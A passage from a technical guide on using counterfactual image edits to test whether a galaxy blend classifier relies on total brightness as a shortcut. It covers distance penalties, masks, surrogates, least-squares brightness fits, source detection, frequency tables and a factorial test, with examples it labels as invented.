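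$$\beta\,\ell\big(\hat f(\mathcal{D}(\hat z_t)),\,y'\big)+\lambda_1\lVert z_t-z_0\rVert_1+\lambda_2\lVert z_t-z_0\rVert_2$$

The first term uses a classification loss $\ell$ to measure how far the current image is from the target class, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this term moves the image toward that class. The decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the clean estimate $\hat z_t$ into an image, and $\hat f$ is a smoothed copy of the classifier. The loss is computed on the clean estimate because a classifier trained on clean images gives unreliable gradients on noisy ones.

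The second term is the L1 distance between latent vectors, which favours edits that leave most of the latent values unchanged. The third is the L2 distance, which mainly discourages large changes. There is no separate term for realism, because the generative model keeps the image realistic each time it removes some noise.

SCE-LITE-HQ uses existing models, such as Stable Diffusion 3 for photographs of faces, so you don't need to train a generator. It took 0.66 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor, while two earlier diffusion methods, ACE and DiME, took 25 and 27 seconds.

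Diffusion models can have trouble with brightness, however. According to *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed* (2023), versions of Stable Diffusion up to 2.1 always generated images of medium brightness. In common designs, even the noisiest training images keep a trace of the original, from which the model can learn to infer the overall brightness, but generation starts from pure noise, which has no such trace. The paper's correction makes the noisiest training images pure noise, which restores the full range of brightness. Rectified flow also includes pure noise in training, since the formula above leaves only noise at $t=1$.

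*A Probabilistic Formulation of Offset Noise in Diffusion Models* (2024) tested diffusion models on artificial data in which every level of brightness was equally common. The models generated too few very dark and very bright examples, especially when the data had many dimensions.

Counterfactual methods usually start from a partly noised original image instead of pure noise, so the medium-brightness problem doesn't carry over directly. But the partly noised image still contains information about the original brightness, which the model may use to restore that brightness, counteracting the classifier's gradient. It is unclear how strongly this affects galaxy images, which are mostly dark sky.

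Anyone can test a generator for this before using it by multiplying some galaxy images by 1.5 and by 2, passing them through the encoder and decoder, and checking whether the total flux of the output rises by the same factors. For a diffusion model, the test should include adding and removing noise with the classifier switched off. Repeating the test on images with a neighbour added to each galaxy checks whether the generator preserves structure. If it reproduces one kind of change but loses the other, its edits will be biased regardless of what the classifier relies on.

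### How the distance measure affects the edit

Every method that penalises distance makes some edits cheaper than others. A 64 by 64 image, which has 4,096 pixels, illustrates this. Suppose an edit adds a total flux $F$. If it spreads the light evenly, each pixel gains $F/4096$, and the L2 distance is

$$\sqrt{4096\,(F/4096)^2}=\frac{F}{64}\approx 0.016F$$

If the light forms a compact Gaussian source with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ pixels, the L2 distance is $F/(2\sigma\sqrt{\pi})$. For $\sigma=2$ this is about $0.141F$, nine times as much. The L1 distance is exactly $F$ for both edits, because it adds up the changes.

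*Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) found the corresponding pattern in photographs. Limiting the L2 distance typically gave changes that were spread over the whole image rather than centred on the object. Limiting the L1 distance gave extremely sparse changes, often with odd colours. The paper settled on the L1.5 distance as a compromise. This distance is calculated by raising the size of each change to the power 1.5, adding the results, and taking the 1.5th root of the sum.

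| Distance | Even glow | Compact source, $\sigma=2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $F$ | $F$ | 1 |
| L1.5 | $0.063F$ | $0.26F$ | 4 |
| L2 | $0.016F$ | $0.141F$ | 9 |

The compact source could be a new neighbour or extra light in an existing galaxy of the same shape, so none of the three measures ranks the brighter galaxy above the pair.

The choice of distance also affects which pixels the counterfactual brightens. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, $\sum_i w_i x_i$, the edit that raises the score most within a fixed L2 budget changes each pixel in proportion to its weight $w_i$. With L1.5 the change is proportional to $w_i^2$, and with L1 only the pixel with the largest weight changes.

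A pure brightness classifier has equal weights everywhere. Under L2, its best edit brightens every pixel equally, which points clearly to brightness. Under L1, every way of distributing the same amount of added light is equally good, so tiny differences between the weights decide the result. If one pixel has a slightly larger weight, the edit puts all the added light there. It could then look like a new compact source, even though the classifier is adding up light across the image.

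An even glow may be unrealistic, because astronomers usually subtract the light of the sky, so the background of an image averages about zero. A generator trained on sky-subtracted images may therefore not produce one. The search must then add the light to the galaxy or to a new source. L2 still penalizes broad changes less, since a source with $\sigma=4$ has half the L2 penalty of one with $\sigma=2$ and the same total light. The search may therefore add light to a galaxy's outskirts, which makes the galaxy larger as well as brighter.

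These numbers apply to distances between pixels. SCE-LITE-HQ and the method of Lenkiewicz and colleagues measure distances between latent vectors, so the penalty for a brightness change depends on the encoder. A user can check this by encoding the original image, a version with doubled flux and a version with an added twin, then measuring how far each version's latent vector is from the original's. If doubling the flux moves the vector much farther than adding the twin does, the penalty will favour edits that add neighbours over edits that change brightness.

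### Masks and sparsity penalties

Many methods try to limit edits to a few features or a small area, because people can understand such edits more easily. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) scores this with the Hoyer sparsity,

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}-\lVert\Delta\rVert_1/\lVert\Delta\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between original and edited image and $d$ is the number of values in it. The score is 1 when a single value changes and 0 when all values change equally.

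On the pixels of the 64 by 64 image, the sparsity score is 0, the worst possible, for an even glow and about 0.9 for the compact source. The paper avoids this by comparing an encoder's representations of the two images instead of their pixels. If the encoder keeps brightness in one or two numbers, a global brightening can score as very sparse, so a sparsity penalty is much less harmful there than on pixels.

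Masks cause a more direct problem because they can remove faint, diffuse changes. At each step, SCE-LITE-HQ blurs the absolute difference between the current image and the original, and resets every area where the blurred difference is below a threshold. In the worked example, the compact source and the glow add the same flux, but the source changes its central pixel by about $0.04F$, while the glow changes each pixel by $0.00024F$. If we ignore the blur, any threshold between these values removes the glow completely and keeps at least part of the source.

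Thresholding would keep only part of an edit that brightens a whole galaxy. For a Gaussian profile, a threshold at 20 per cent of the central change removes 20 per cent of the added light, all of it from the outskirts. The remaining edit brightens only the core, so the change looks less global than it was.

SCE-LITE-HQ also makes a second counterfactual for each image, using a mask that blocks the areas changed in the first. This helps find a second local cue. But if the first edit brightened the galaxy, the second must change other areas, and if the network adds up light, the second edit may add light to empty sky. The two edits could then wrongly suggest that the network uses both brightness and neighbours.

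Masks improve the images by the usual measures. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* compared masked and unmasked edits of 100 images of zebras and sorrel horses. Adding a mask to edits in latent space improved the FID, a measure of realism where lower is better, from 70.1 to 48.6. It also raised the sparsity score from 0.56 to 0.81, and the edits still changed the predicted class in 99 per cent of cases. The paper notes that latent edits, especially with masks, make fewer global modifications. This helps reveal local cues such as a zebra's stripes, but makes a global cue such as brightness harder to find.

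### Region constraints

A region constraint is stricter than a mask that adapts during the search. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) confines edits to an area fixed in advance and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The paper illustrates the need for this with a photograph of a jay that an earlier method edited until the classifier's answer became "bulbul", another bird. The edit altered the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Nobody could tell which change had affected the classifier's answer, and a viewer might pick the one they expected.

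Constraining each edit to a region makes it possible to change only the head or only the body. If the class changes, the cause must lie in the chosen region. The algorithm removes the region's content and fills it in again, using the classifier's gradient and a generative model trained for this task. The user can draw the region, or the algorithm can choose it from a heatmap by adding up the values in each small square cell and selecting the highest-scoring cells, up to a set share of the image.

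Edits between zebras and sorrels that were confined to 10 per cent of the image reached an FID of 8.0, compared with 33.1 for the best earlier method. They changed the predicted class in about 95 per cent of cases. Part of the gain in realism comes from leaving the other 90 per cent of each image unedited.

The case for restricting edits to a region is strong when the suspected cue has a location. It is weaker for total flux, because no region contains only the flux. The restriction identifies where the decisive change was but not what kind of change it was, because an edit within a region that covers the galaxy can still alter brightness, size and shape together.

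For galaxies, the choice of the region that can be edited can determine the finding. An edit confined to the galaxy can brighten it but can't add a separate neighbour, while the reverse is true of an edit confined to empty sky. Choosing the region by heatmap doesn't help, because the heatmap will probably highlight the galaxy whether the network relies on its light or its shape. An edit confined to that area could then make a network that relies on structure look as if it relied on brightness.

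The first search should therefore be free to change any part of the image. Limiting edits to one region is more useful afterwards, for comparing an edit to the galaxy alone with an edit to the sky alone.

### Pushing edits past the classifier's boundary

A standard search stops soon after the prediction changes, so the edited image lies just past the classifier's boundary between the classes. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, see this as a weakness because the learned boundary may differ from the true one. A digit edited only until the classifier labels it a "6" may therefore lack the features of a real 6.

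The method trains a flow model on latent vectors and the classes that the classifier predicts for them. Running the flow in one direction removes information about the current class, and running it in the other adds information about the target class. Small steps back and forth gradually blend the two classes until the classifier predicts the target class. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, not its gradients, so it also works with a program that outputs only labels.

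A second variant continues after that point. It adds slightly more target-class information than it removes, and Cao and colleagues call the resulting edits "reliable". They tested both variants on the ten galaxy classes, with a classifier trained on a fifth of the data. They labeled every edited image with its target class and used these images as extra training data.

| Training data | Accuracy |
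|---|---|
| One fifth of the images | 81.1% |
| The same, plus all standard edits | 79.7% |
| The same, plus all reliable edits | 82.4% |
| All original images | 85.3% |

The reliable edits helped and the standard ones did harm. This fits the explanation that standard edits lie on the weak classifier's decision boundary, so many of them are mislabeled.

Reliable edits are therefore better training data, but standard edits are better for finding a shortcut. A network that has learned brightness will wrongly label a lone galaxy "blended" once it is bright enough. The standard edit stops as soon as the label changes, so it shows a brighter lone galaxy. A reliable edit continues towards typical blended images and is likely to add a neighbour, which makes it look like an edit for a network that recognises pairs.

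Cao and colleagues suggest that reliable edits can help to identify shortcut learning, because these edits keep features unrelated to the class similar to the original. They leave this for future work, but the idea has some merit, because their flow learns from the classifier's predictions. Its target class is therefore whatever the classifier labels as blended, including some bright isolated galaxies. But if the classes are equally common and a flux threshold gets 90 per cent of each right, then 90 per cent of the images it labels as blended really contain a second galaxy, and the flow will learn to add one. Reliable edits are most useful beside standard ones. If the standard edit only brightens the galaxy and the reliable edit then adds a neighbour, the classifier didn't need the neighbour to label the image as blended.

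### Explaining a smoothed copy of the classifier

The gradients of a trained network are often noisy, and following them can produce adversarial examples. SCE-LITE-HQ therefore follows the gradients of a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the first one's outputs. Its training includes three further terms that make it smoother:

- MixUp, which trains on weighted averages of two images with the same weighted average of their labels
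- label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence
- adversarial training, which trains on images with small changes chosen to cause errors.

Zeid and Bender measured the benefit with the non-adversarial rate, the share of successful edits that change the predictions of both the original classifier and a smoothed one. In a test on hair colour, the rate rose from 44.4 per cent with the original's gradients to 86.7 per cent with the surrogate's. But the comparison is biased towards the surrogate, because edits made with a smoothed network are likely to pass a test that uses a similarly smoothed network.

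To reveal the original classifier's shortcuts, the surrogate has to rely on the same cues. Matching the original's outputs on the training images doesn't guarantee this, because brightness and structure indicate the same class in most of those images. A surrogate that uses structure can therefore closely match an original that uses brightness. The surrogate's edits would add neighbours, and many of these edits would also change the original's prediction, because neighbours add light.

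The smoothing terms could alter the balance further. Adversarial training makes the surrogate less responsive to small changes, and a faint glow over the whole frame is the change that adds the most flux within an L2 limit. The surrogate may therefore become less sensitive to brightness than the original.

With galaxy images, MixUp could have the opposite effect and make the surrogate rely more on brightness. The average of two isolated galaxies at different positions is an image of two galaxies, which MixUp labels "isolated". Its total flux lies between those of the two originals, so its brightness still fits the label, but its structure doesn't. If every galaxy is centred in its image, the two overlap almost completely and the effect should be small.

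Zeid and Bender also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the original classifier's gradients over several noisy versions of an image. It reached a non-adversarial rate of 80.0 per cent without a second network. For a shortcut search, the slightly lower rate seems worth accepting because the edits come from the classifier under examination. Anyone who uses a surrogate can brighten some test images by known factors and check whether the surrogate's logit changes as much as the original classifier's.

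### Choices for the galaxy case

| Choice | Setting for a brightness search | What could otherwise happen |
|---|---|---|
| Type of edit | Latent search or diffusion guidance | Region swaps turn extra light into a local patch |
| Generator | One that reproduces known changes in both flux and structure | The generator favours the change it draws best |
| Distance | L2 or L1.5 if measured on pixels; compare costs first if measured in latent space | L1 on pixels can concentrate the light in a false source |
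| Realism | Typical of all training images | Typical of the target class adds a neighbour |
| Masks and regions | None in the first search | A mask removes faint, widespread changes |
| Stopping point | Just past the classifier's boundary | Later edits show features the classifier didn't need |
| Gradients | From the original classifier, averaged if noisy | A surrogate may rely on different cues |

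## Measuring what the edits changed

Someone who expects a brightness shortcut may notice that an edited galaxy is brighter and overlook a change in its shape. Instead of judging by eye, one can measure the uniform brightness change separately from all other changes, and count the sources in the image before and after the edit.

### The reconstruction as the baseline

Comparing the edited image with the original measures the generator's errors as well as the edit. In a latent search, a decoder produces the edited image, and Theobald and colleagues note that decoding an image's latent vector only approximately reproduces the image. If a decoder loses 10 per cent of a galaxy's light and the search then brightens the galaxy by 30 per cent, the result has 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17 times the original flux, so the measured increase is 17 per cent instead of 30.

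A better baseline is the reconstruction $\tilde x$, which the decoder produces from the unedited latent vector. *Galaxy Morphology Classification with Counterfactual Explanation* uses this baseline. For a diffusion model, the equivalent is to add noise to the original and remove it with the classifier switched off. The edited and unedited runs need the same random noise, or the difference between their outputs will include chance variation. The classifier should also put the reconstruction in the same class as the original. If it doesn't, the generator's errors have already changed the class, and we can learn little about the edit by comparing the reconstruction with the edited image.

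The measurement, like the flux-only rule, should use only the pixels the classifier receives. The model in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* receives only the central 96 by 96 pixels of a 160 by 160 image, so the researchers matched the flux of their edited galaxies inside that crop.

### Separating brightness from structure

A least-squares fit describes each pixel $i$ of the edited image as

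$$x'_i = a\,\tilde x_i + b + r_i$$

The number $a$ multiplies the whole image, $b$ adds the same amount to every pixel, and $r_i$ is the remainder. The fit chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the sum of the squared remainders as small as possible:

$$a=\frac{\sum_i(\tilde x_i-\bar{\tilde x})(x'_i-\bar{x}')}{\sum_i(\tilde x_i-\bar{\tilde x})^2},\qquad b=\bar{x}'-a\,\bar{\tilde x}$$

where a bar marks the average over all pixels. The remainder contains whatever a uniform brightness change cannot produce, such as a new galaxy.

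The total change is $x'-\tilde x=[(a-1)\tilde x+b]+r$. Least squares makes the remainder uncorrelated with the bracket, so the squares of the two parts add up exactly. The share of the squared change that $a$ and $b$ account for is therefore

$$\text{share}=1-\frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{\sum_i(x'_i-\tilde x_i)^2}$$

A strip of eight pixels is small enough to check by hand. The reconstruction is a galaxy with the values 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0.

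| Edit | Edited strip | $a$ | $b$ | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact doubling | 0, 4, 12, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| Brighter and slightly wider | 0, 4, 11, 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.81 | 0.24 | 97% |
| Identical second galaxy | 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, 2, 6, 2 | 0.60 | 1.75 | 40% |
| Doubling, with values capped at 8 | 0, 4, 8, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 79% |
| Galaxy moved by one pixel | 0, 0, 2, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 32% |

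For the brighter and slightly wider galaxy, the changes are 0, 2, 5, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, and their squares add up to 34. The squared remainders add up to 0.86, so the share is 1 − 0.86/34, or 97 per cent.

The second galaxy's share is as high as 40 per cent because the strip has so little sky. The fit spreads part of the new light over every pixel as $b$ and lowers $a$ to compensate, although the first galaxy hasn't changed. In a 64 by 64 image, with a compact galaxy whose standard deviation is two pixels, the share for an identical, well-separated neighbour falls to about 1 per cent.

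The share must be of the squared change rather than the added flux. Because the fit includes $b$, the remainders always sum to zero, so $a$ and $b$ account for all of the added flux even when the light came from a new galaxy.

#### When the fit misleads

Capped pixel values make a pure brightness change look partly structural. The capped strip in the table has doubled everywhere except at its centre, but the share is only 79 per cent. This can happen in real pipelines such as that of Farrens, Lacan and colleagues (2021). In *Deep Transfer Learning for Blended Source Identification in Galaxy Survey Data*, they rescaled their galaxy images to whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a pixel near 255 has almost no room to brighten. Leaving capped pixels out of the fit avoids the problem if enough others remain.

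A nonlinear scaling causes a similar problem at every pixel. *Deblending overlapping galaxies in DECaLS using Transformer-Based algorithm* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) prepares multi-band images with $\tanh(\sinh^{-1}u)$, which equals $u/\sqrt{1+u^2}$, where $u$ is the pixel value divided by a typical maximum. Doubling the flux of a faint pixel almost doubles its scaled value, but doubling it for a pixel at $u=1$ raises the scaled value from 0.71 to 0.89, or 26 per cent, so no single $a$ fits both. The scaling is reversible, so the fit should use the unscaled pixel values.

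A shifted object causes the opposite error. Moving the galaxy by one pixel doesn't change its brightness or shape, but the fit gives a galaxy at 37 per cent of its original brightness, plus a large remainder. Aligning the two images on the galaxy's centre before fitting fixes this.

Colour images need a separate fit for each band, because a galaxy that brightens in red and dims in blue can keep the same total flux. It's also sensible to run the fit on reconstructions with known changes, such as a galaxy made twice as bright and one with an added twin, and to use those results to choose a cut-off for "mostly brightness" before measuring any counterfactuals. Even if brightness accounts for 97 per cent of an edit, the classifier might have responded to the other 3 per cent. Passing the separated parts back through the classifier tests this.

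### Did a second galaxy appear?

A large remainder could be a neighbour, a wider disc or a ring around the galaxy. A source detector is a more direct way to check for neighbours.

Searches under several wordings found no published counterfactual study of a classifier that separates blended from isolated galaxies, so the galaxy example here is constructed. BlendHunter is a real classifier of this kind. Farrens and colleagues built it from an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and trained the last layers on simulated images of 51 by 51 pixels, half with one galaxy and half with a second galaxy added at a random position. Total flux could be a shortcut cue here too, unless the rescaling to 0–255 removed it, but they didn't test for this.

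Farrens and colleagues compared BlendHunter with SEP, a Python version of the standard detection program SourceExtractor. SEP finds groups of connected pixels that stand out from the noise. It then slices each group at a series of brightness levels and counts a separate peak as another source if it has enough flux compared with the main one. They used a relative detection threshold of 1.5, a minimum of five pixels, 32 levels and a minimum contrast of 0.005.

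For a counterfactual, the check has four steps:

1. Run the detector on the reconstruction and on the edited image with the same settings.
2. Match sources that lie within two pixels of each other, the radius that both Farrens and colleagues and Mendoza and colleagues used to match detections to known positions.
3. Count any unmatched source in the edited image as new.
4. Measure how much the flux of the matched source changed.

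The detection threshold should be the same absolute brightness in both images. Generated images can be smoother than real ones, and if the program sets its threshold from the noise in each image, a smoother image gets a lower threshold. The program may then count a source as new when it was also in the real image but below the threshold there.

| Sources before → after | Fit (isolated to blended) | Likely change |
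|---|---|---|
| 1 → 1 | $a$ well above 1, high share | The galaxy brightened |
| 1 → 2 | $a$ near 1, low share | A neighbour appeared |
| 1 → 2 | $a$ well above 1, intermediate share | Both |
| 1 → 1 | Low share | The galaxy changed shape, or the detector missed a neighbour |

#### Neighbours that the detector misses

The count is least reliable where the galaxies are close together. On 80,000 realistic test images, SEP correctly labelled 94 per cent of blends with galaxies at least ten pixels apart, but only 69 per cent of closer ones. BlendHunter did 5 to 15 per cent better on the close blends, but a blend classifier is a poor choice for checking the edits because it might itself rely on brightness.

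A missed neighbour is a particular problem because its light is counted in the first galaxy's flux. Mendoza and colleagues measured the flux of a central galaxy after subtracting every neighbour that a detector had found. With SEP as the detector, the median error in the most heavily blended images was about 400 per cent. They attribute such errors mainly to undetected objects, whose light was not subtracted. In a counterfactual, a missed neighbour would make it look as if one galaxy had brightened, which would suggest that the classifier uses brightness as a shortcut.

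In tests by its own developers, the BLISS detector found a larger fraction of the galaxies than SEP at every degree of overlap. BLISS gives the probability that each square of five by five pixels contains the centre of a source, so a user can look for a rise in probability beside the galaxy even if the number of detected sources stays at one. However, it allows at most one source per square, and the probability drops when a source is near the edge of a square, sometimes below one half even if the source is easy to detect.

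No detector can distinguish two identical galaxies, one exactly on top of the other, from a single galaxy twice as bright, because the light of overlapping galaxies adds up and the two images are the same. To test a detector on less extreme overlaps, a user can add neighbours to some reconstructions at known distances and brightnesses and record how many it finds.

### Checking both directions

Edits that change an image's label from "isolated" to "blended" show only what is enough for the network to label it "blended". Suppose a network gives this label to any image that is bright or has two peaks. Brightening a lone galaxy is enough to change its label, so these edits would suggest that the network uses only brightness. Edits in the reverse direction would show that it also uses structure, because changing a bright pair's label to "isolated" requires both dimming the image and removing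 a peak.

A network might instead label an image "blended" only if it is bright and has two peaks. Dimming a pair would then be enough to change its label to "isolated", but changing a faint lone galaxy's label to "blended" would require adding both light and a neighbour. Only a network that relies on brightness alone should give brightness-only edits in both directions.

The fit needs a different cut-off for the reverse edits. If an edit removes one of two equal galaxies that don't overlap, the best fit has $a=0.5$. Halving both galaxies reproduces half of the squared change, so the share is 50 per cent, whereas adding the same galaxy gave about 1 per cent. If the removed galaxy has the same shape as the other but twice the flux, the share is about 80 per cent, even though the change is purely structural.

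The source count is therefore more important in this direction, but dimming can make it wrong too. When the whole image dims, a faint neighbour may drop below the detection threshold, and the count then falls from two to one although the neighbour is still there. Measuring the light at the neighbour's original position distinguishes dimming from removal. Uniform dimming keeps the ratio of the neighbour's light to the other galaxy's the same, whereas removal takes it close to zero.

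### From single images to the model: Counterfactual Frequency tables

One pair of images shows how one galaxy crossed the classifier's boundary. A claim about the model needs many pairs and a way to add them up. Hinns and Martens propose Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) tables for this purpose:

1. A segmentation model divides each image into named regions, such as "rock" or "tree".
2. An edit function changes one region at a time, by blurring it, shifting its colour or filling it with generated content.
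3. The classifier labels the edited image.
4. If the class has changed, the program records the region's name.

For the name $l$, the table's entry is

$$\text{CoF}(l)=\sum_{x}\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\big[\text{label}(S_x^j)=l \,\wedge\, g(i_x,S_x^j)\neq c_x\big]$$

where $S_x^j$ is region $j$ of image $i_x$, $c_x$ is the class that the model first predicted, and $g$ is its prediction after the edit. The bracket counts one for every edit that changed the class.

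The first test used handwritten digits with a different background colour for each digit. Changing the background to the colour of the next digit changed the prediction in every case. A harder test used photographs of actions, and all the climbers in the training set were on natural rock. The network reached 99.43 per cent accuracy on the training images and 21.41 per cent on test images with other surroundings. Blurring regions of the climbing images produced counterfactuals for 21 region names. Rock accounted for 46.2 per cent of the counterfactuals, and trees were second at 11.7 per cent. This was evidence, from the training images alone, that the network used rock as a shortcut for recognising climbing.

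Averaging over all images can hide a cue that appears in only a few of them. In another experiment, the researchers put watermarks on 10 per cent of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras. Filling in the watermark changed the predicted class in only 1.2 per cent of all images, compared with 5.3 per cent for trees. Among images where the segmentation model found a watermark, the figure was 24.5 per cent, the highest in the table. That is still weak evidence by itself, because banners, which nobody had added to the images, reached 23.8 per cent. The results also depend on the tools used to produce them. When the researchers asked a generative model to replace water with grass, it sometimes also altered the faces of people in the boat.

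A search for the tables by name found no follow-up study, so these results are the main evidence for them.

#### Adding a row for brightness

A standard CoF table has no row for overall brightness because its rows are image regions, and overall brightness is not a region. A segmentation model could mark the galaxy, but filling it in would remove both its light and its structure. The "galaxy" row might then show a high frequency whether the network adds up light or counts peaks.

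The framework allows a user to add the missing row. In the digit experiment, Hinns and Martens used a short rule instead of a segmentation model to mark all pixels of the most common colour. A similar rule could mark the whole image, and the edit function could multiply its pixel values by a fixed factor, so that the row would record targeted edits.

Another option is to count the counterfactuals by outcome, using the measurements on free edits. Each counterfactual gets one line with its $a$, $b$, share, source counts and original flux, and the final table has a row for each outcome, such as "brightened, no second source". Hinns and Martens likewise store extra details for each counterfactual, such as which corner a watermark is in, so that a user can filter the table later.

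### An example with 50 counterfactuals

The following numbers are invented. A researcher makes counterfactuals for 50 isolated galaxies, one per galaxy, with "blended" as the target class.

| Outcome | Number | Share of the 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightened, no second source | 46 | 92% |
| Second source, first galaxy unchanged | 2 | 4% |
| Both | 1 | 2% |
| Neither | 1 | 2% |

Another 50 galaxies would give a slightly different percentage. The Wilson interval estimates this uncertainty from the observed proportion $p$ and the number of images $n$:

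$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence, $p=0.92$ and $n=50$, the Wilson interval runs from 81 to 97 per cent. The more familiar formula, $p\pm z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, works badly near 0 and 100 per cent. If all 50 edits had only brightened the galaxy, this formula would give an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval would run from 93 to 100 per cent.

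The interval covers only sampling error, not neighbours that the detector missed. If all 50 edits had added a close neighbour, and the detector had missed 31 per cent of them, as SEP did in the test by Farrens and colleagues, about 16 edits would wrongly count as having no second source, far fewer than 46. This rough estimate is too low if the generator tends to put neighbours only two or three pixels from the galaxy, where SEP misses many more.

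The researcher should also say how many searches failed. If 80 galaxies yielded only 50 successful counterfactuals, the 92 per cent applies only to galaxies whose classification the search could change. Several edits of the same galaxy don't count as separate observations, since they are likely to resemble each other.

### Sampling across the brightness range

A random sample of 50 would consist mostly of faint galaxies, and the classifier might treat bright ones differently. A galaxy just below a brightness threshold needs only a little more light to cross it. A very faint one may need more light than the generator can add to a single galaxy, so the search may add a neighbouring galaxy instead.

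A researcher can avoid this by dividing the images into groups by total flux, for example five, and drawing the same number from each. The foundation-model study divided its galaxies into five groups by how extended they were, to test whether its model relied on that property. It replaced every galaxy with a compact blob and measured how well the model still predicted redshift, with $R^2=1$ for perfect predictions. $R^2$ was 0.671 for the most compact fifth of galaxies and 0.309 for the most extended fifth. The researchers argue that if the blobs had only confused the model by looking unnatural, its predictions would have worsened similarly in all five groups.

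Grouping galaxies by brightness allows a similar test here. Suppose a network labels every image with a total flux above $T$ as "blended". To change the label, an edit has to make an isolated galaxy with a flux of $T/4$ four times as bright, but one with a flux of $T/1.2$ only 1.2 times as bright. Both edits end just above $T$, so a plot of final flux against starting flux would be a nearly flat line. If the network instead relies on the presence of a neighbour, brighter galaxies should generally stay brighter after the edit, and the line should rise.

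Bright isolated galaxies need separate treatment because a network with this shortcut already labels them "blended", so a sample of only correctly classified images would exclude them. They are among the most useful cases because a counterfactual search for the class "isolated" can start from them. If the search dims such a galaxy, the removal of a neighbour cannot explain the new label, since the galaxy never had one.

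Small groups give wide confidence intervals. If nine of the ten edits in one group only brighten the galaxy, the Wilson interval runs from 60 to 98 per cent, so comparing groups takes more than 50 images in total. A researcher who wants one percentage for the whole survey must also weight each group by its share of the galaxies, because equal-sized groups overrepresent bright galaxies.

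## Confirming the finding by changing brightness and structure separately

If 46 of 50 free edits only brighten the galaxy, the classifier probably relies on total flux, but it might have responded to some smaller change in the same edits. To test the flux hypothesis, a researcher can make targeted edits that change either the flux or the structure while keeping the other fixed.

### The four-image design

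The simplest complete test uses four images made from the same galaxies. Two show a single galaxy, one at low total flux and one at high. The other two show a pair of galaxies at the same two flux levels. At each level, the researcher matches the flux by rescaling the pair's brightness until its total flux equals that of the single galaxy, so the two images differ in structure but not in total light.

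The following logits are invented. A positive logit means that the classifier labels the image "blended".

| | Low total flux | High total flux | Effect of brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One galaxy | −2.0 | +1.2 | 3.2 |
| Two galaxies | −1.6 | +1.6 | 3.2 |
| Effect of structure | 0.4 | 0.4 | |

The classifier correctly labels the faint single galaxy and the bright pair, which are the usual combinations in its training data. But it wrongly labels the bright single galaxy "blended" and the faint pair "isolated", as a classifier that relies on flux would.

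If $\ell$ is the logit, the subscripts 1 and 2 give the number of galaxies, and L and H stand for low and high flux, the average effects are

$$B=\tfrac12\big[(\ell_{1H}-\ell_{1L})+(\ell_{2H}-\ell_{2L})\big],\qquad S=\tfrac12\big[(\ell_{2L}-\ell_{1L})+(\ell_{2H}-\ell_{1H})\big]$$

Here the brightness effect $B$ is 3.2 and the structure effect $S$ is 0.4. Their ratio of eight to one depends on the flux levels, because a larger step in flux would usually give a larger $B$. A sensible step is the typical difference in flux between the classes in the training data, which is a factor of two for equal galaxies. $S$ is informative on its own, because replacing one galaxy with two is the change the classifier is supposed to detect, and here it doesn't change the label at either flux level.

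#### Interactions

In the table, doubling the flux has the same effect on one galaxy as on two. When the effects differ, the two cues interact. The interaction is

$$I=(\ell_{2H}-\ell_{1H})-(\ell_{2L}-\ell_{1L})$$

which is zero for the logits above. Suppose instead that the logits were −2.0 for one faint galaxy, −1.7 for one bright galaxy, −1.8 for two faint ones and +1.6 for two bright ones. The average effects would be 1.85 for brightness and 1.75 for structure, as if the classifier simply added up two equally important cues. But the interaction is 3.1, because neither cue does much without the other. The interaction would be negative if either cue were enough alone.

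These calculations should use logits, not probabilities. A rise of 0.4 in the logit increases the probability by 4.9 percentage points from a logit of −2.0, by 6.3 points from 1.2, and by less than 0.1 points from 6.0. Probabilities can therefore show an interaction that comes only from converting the logits. For a network with one output per class, the logit is the "blended" output minus the "isolated" output, both taken before the conversion to probabilities.

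One set of four images shows how the classifier treats only one pair of galaxies, so the researcher should repeat the test with many pairs and average the results. If $I$ varies between sets with a standard deviation of 1.0, an average over 100 sets has a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.2.

The width of this interval matters when $I$ is close to zero. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* includes a similar two-by-two test that groups galaxies by their properties instead of editing them. The researchers split 13,551 galaxies at the median of two properties, dust and faintness within a small central aperture. The estimated interaction between the two properties in their effect on the odds of a correct redshift prediction was 0.06 ± 0.46 on the logit scale. This is consistent with no interaction, but also with one of 0.4, which is as large as the whole structure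 effect in the invented example.

### Keeping the noise the same

Multiplying an image's pixel values by two also doubles its noise. A real galaxy twice as bright under the same sky would have about the same background noise, so the edited image is too grainy. Halving the pixel values makes the image too smooth. A classifier that responds to graininess could therefore seem to respond to brightness.

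With simulated galaxies, the solution is to set the flux and structure first and add the noise last. Real images already contain noise that nobody can subtract, but a researcher can start with bright galaxies and only dim them. Let A and B be images of two isolated galaxies, each at the high flux level and with the same noise level, which counts as 1. After shifting B so that its galaxy lies beside the one in A, the researcher can make all four images as follows:

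| Image | Recipe | Noise after rescaling | Noise to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One galaxy, high flux | A | 1.00 | none |
| One galaxy, low flux | A/2 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Two galaxies, high flux | A/2 + B/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Two galaxies, low flux | A/4 + B/4 | 0.35 | 0.94 |

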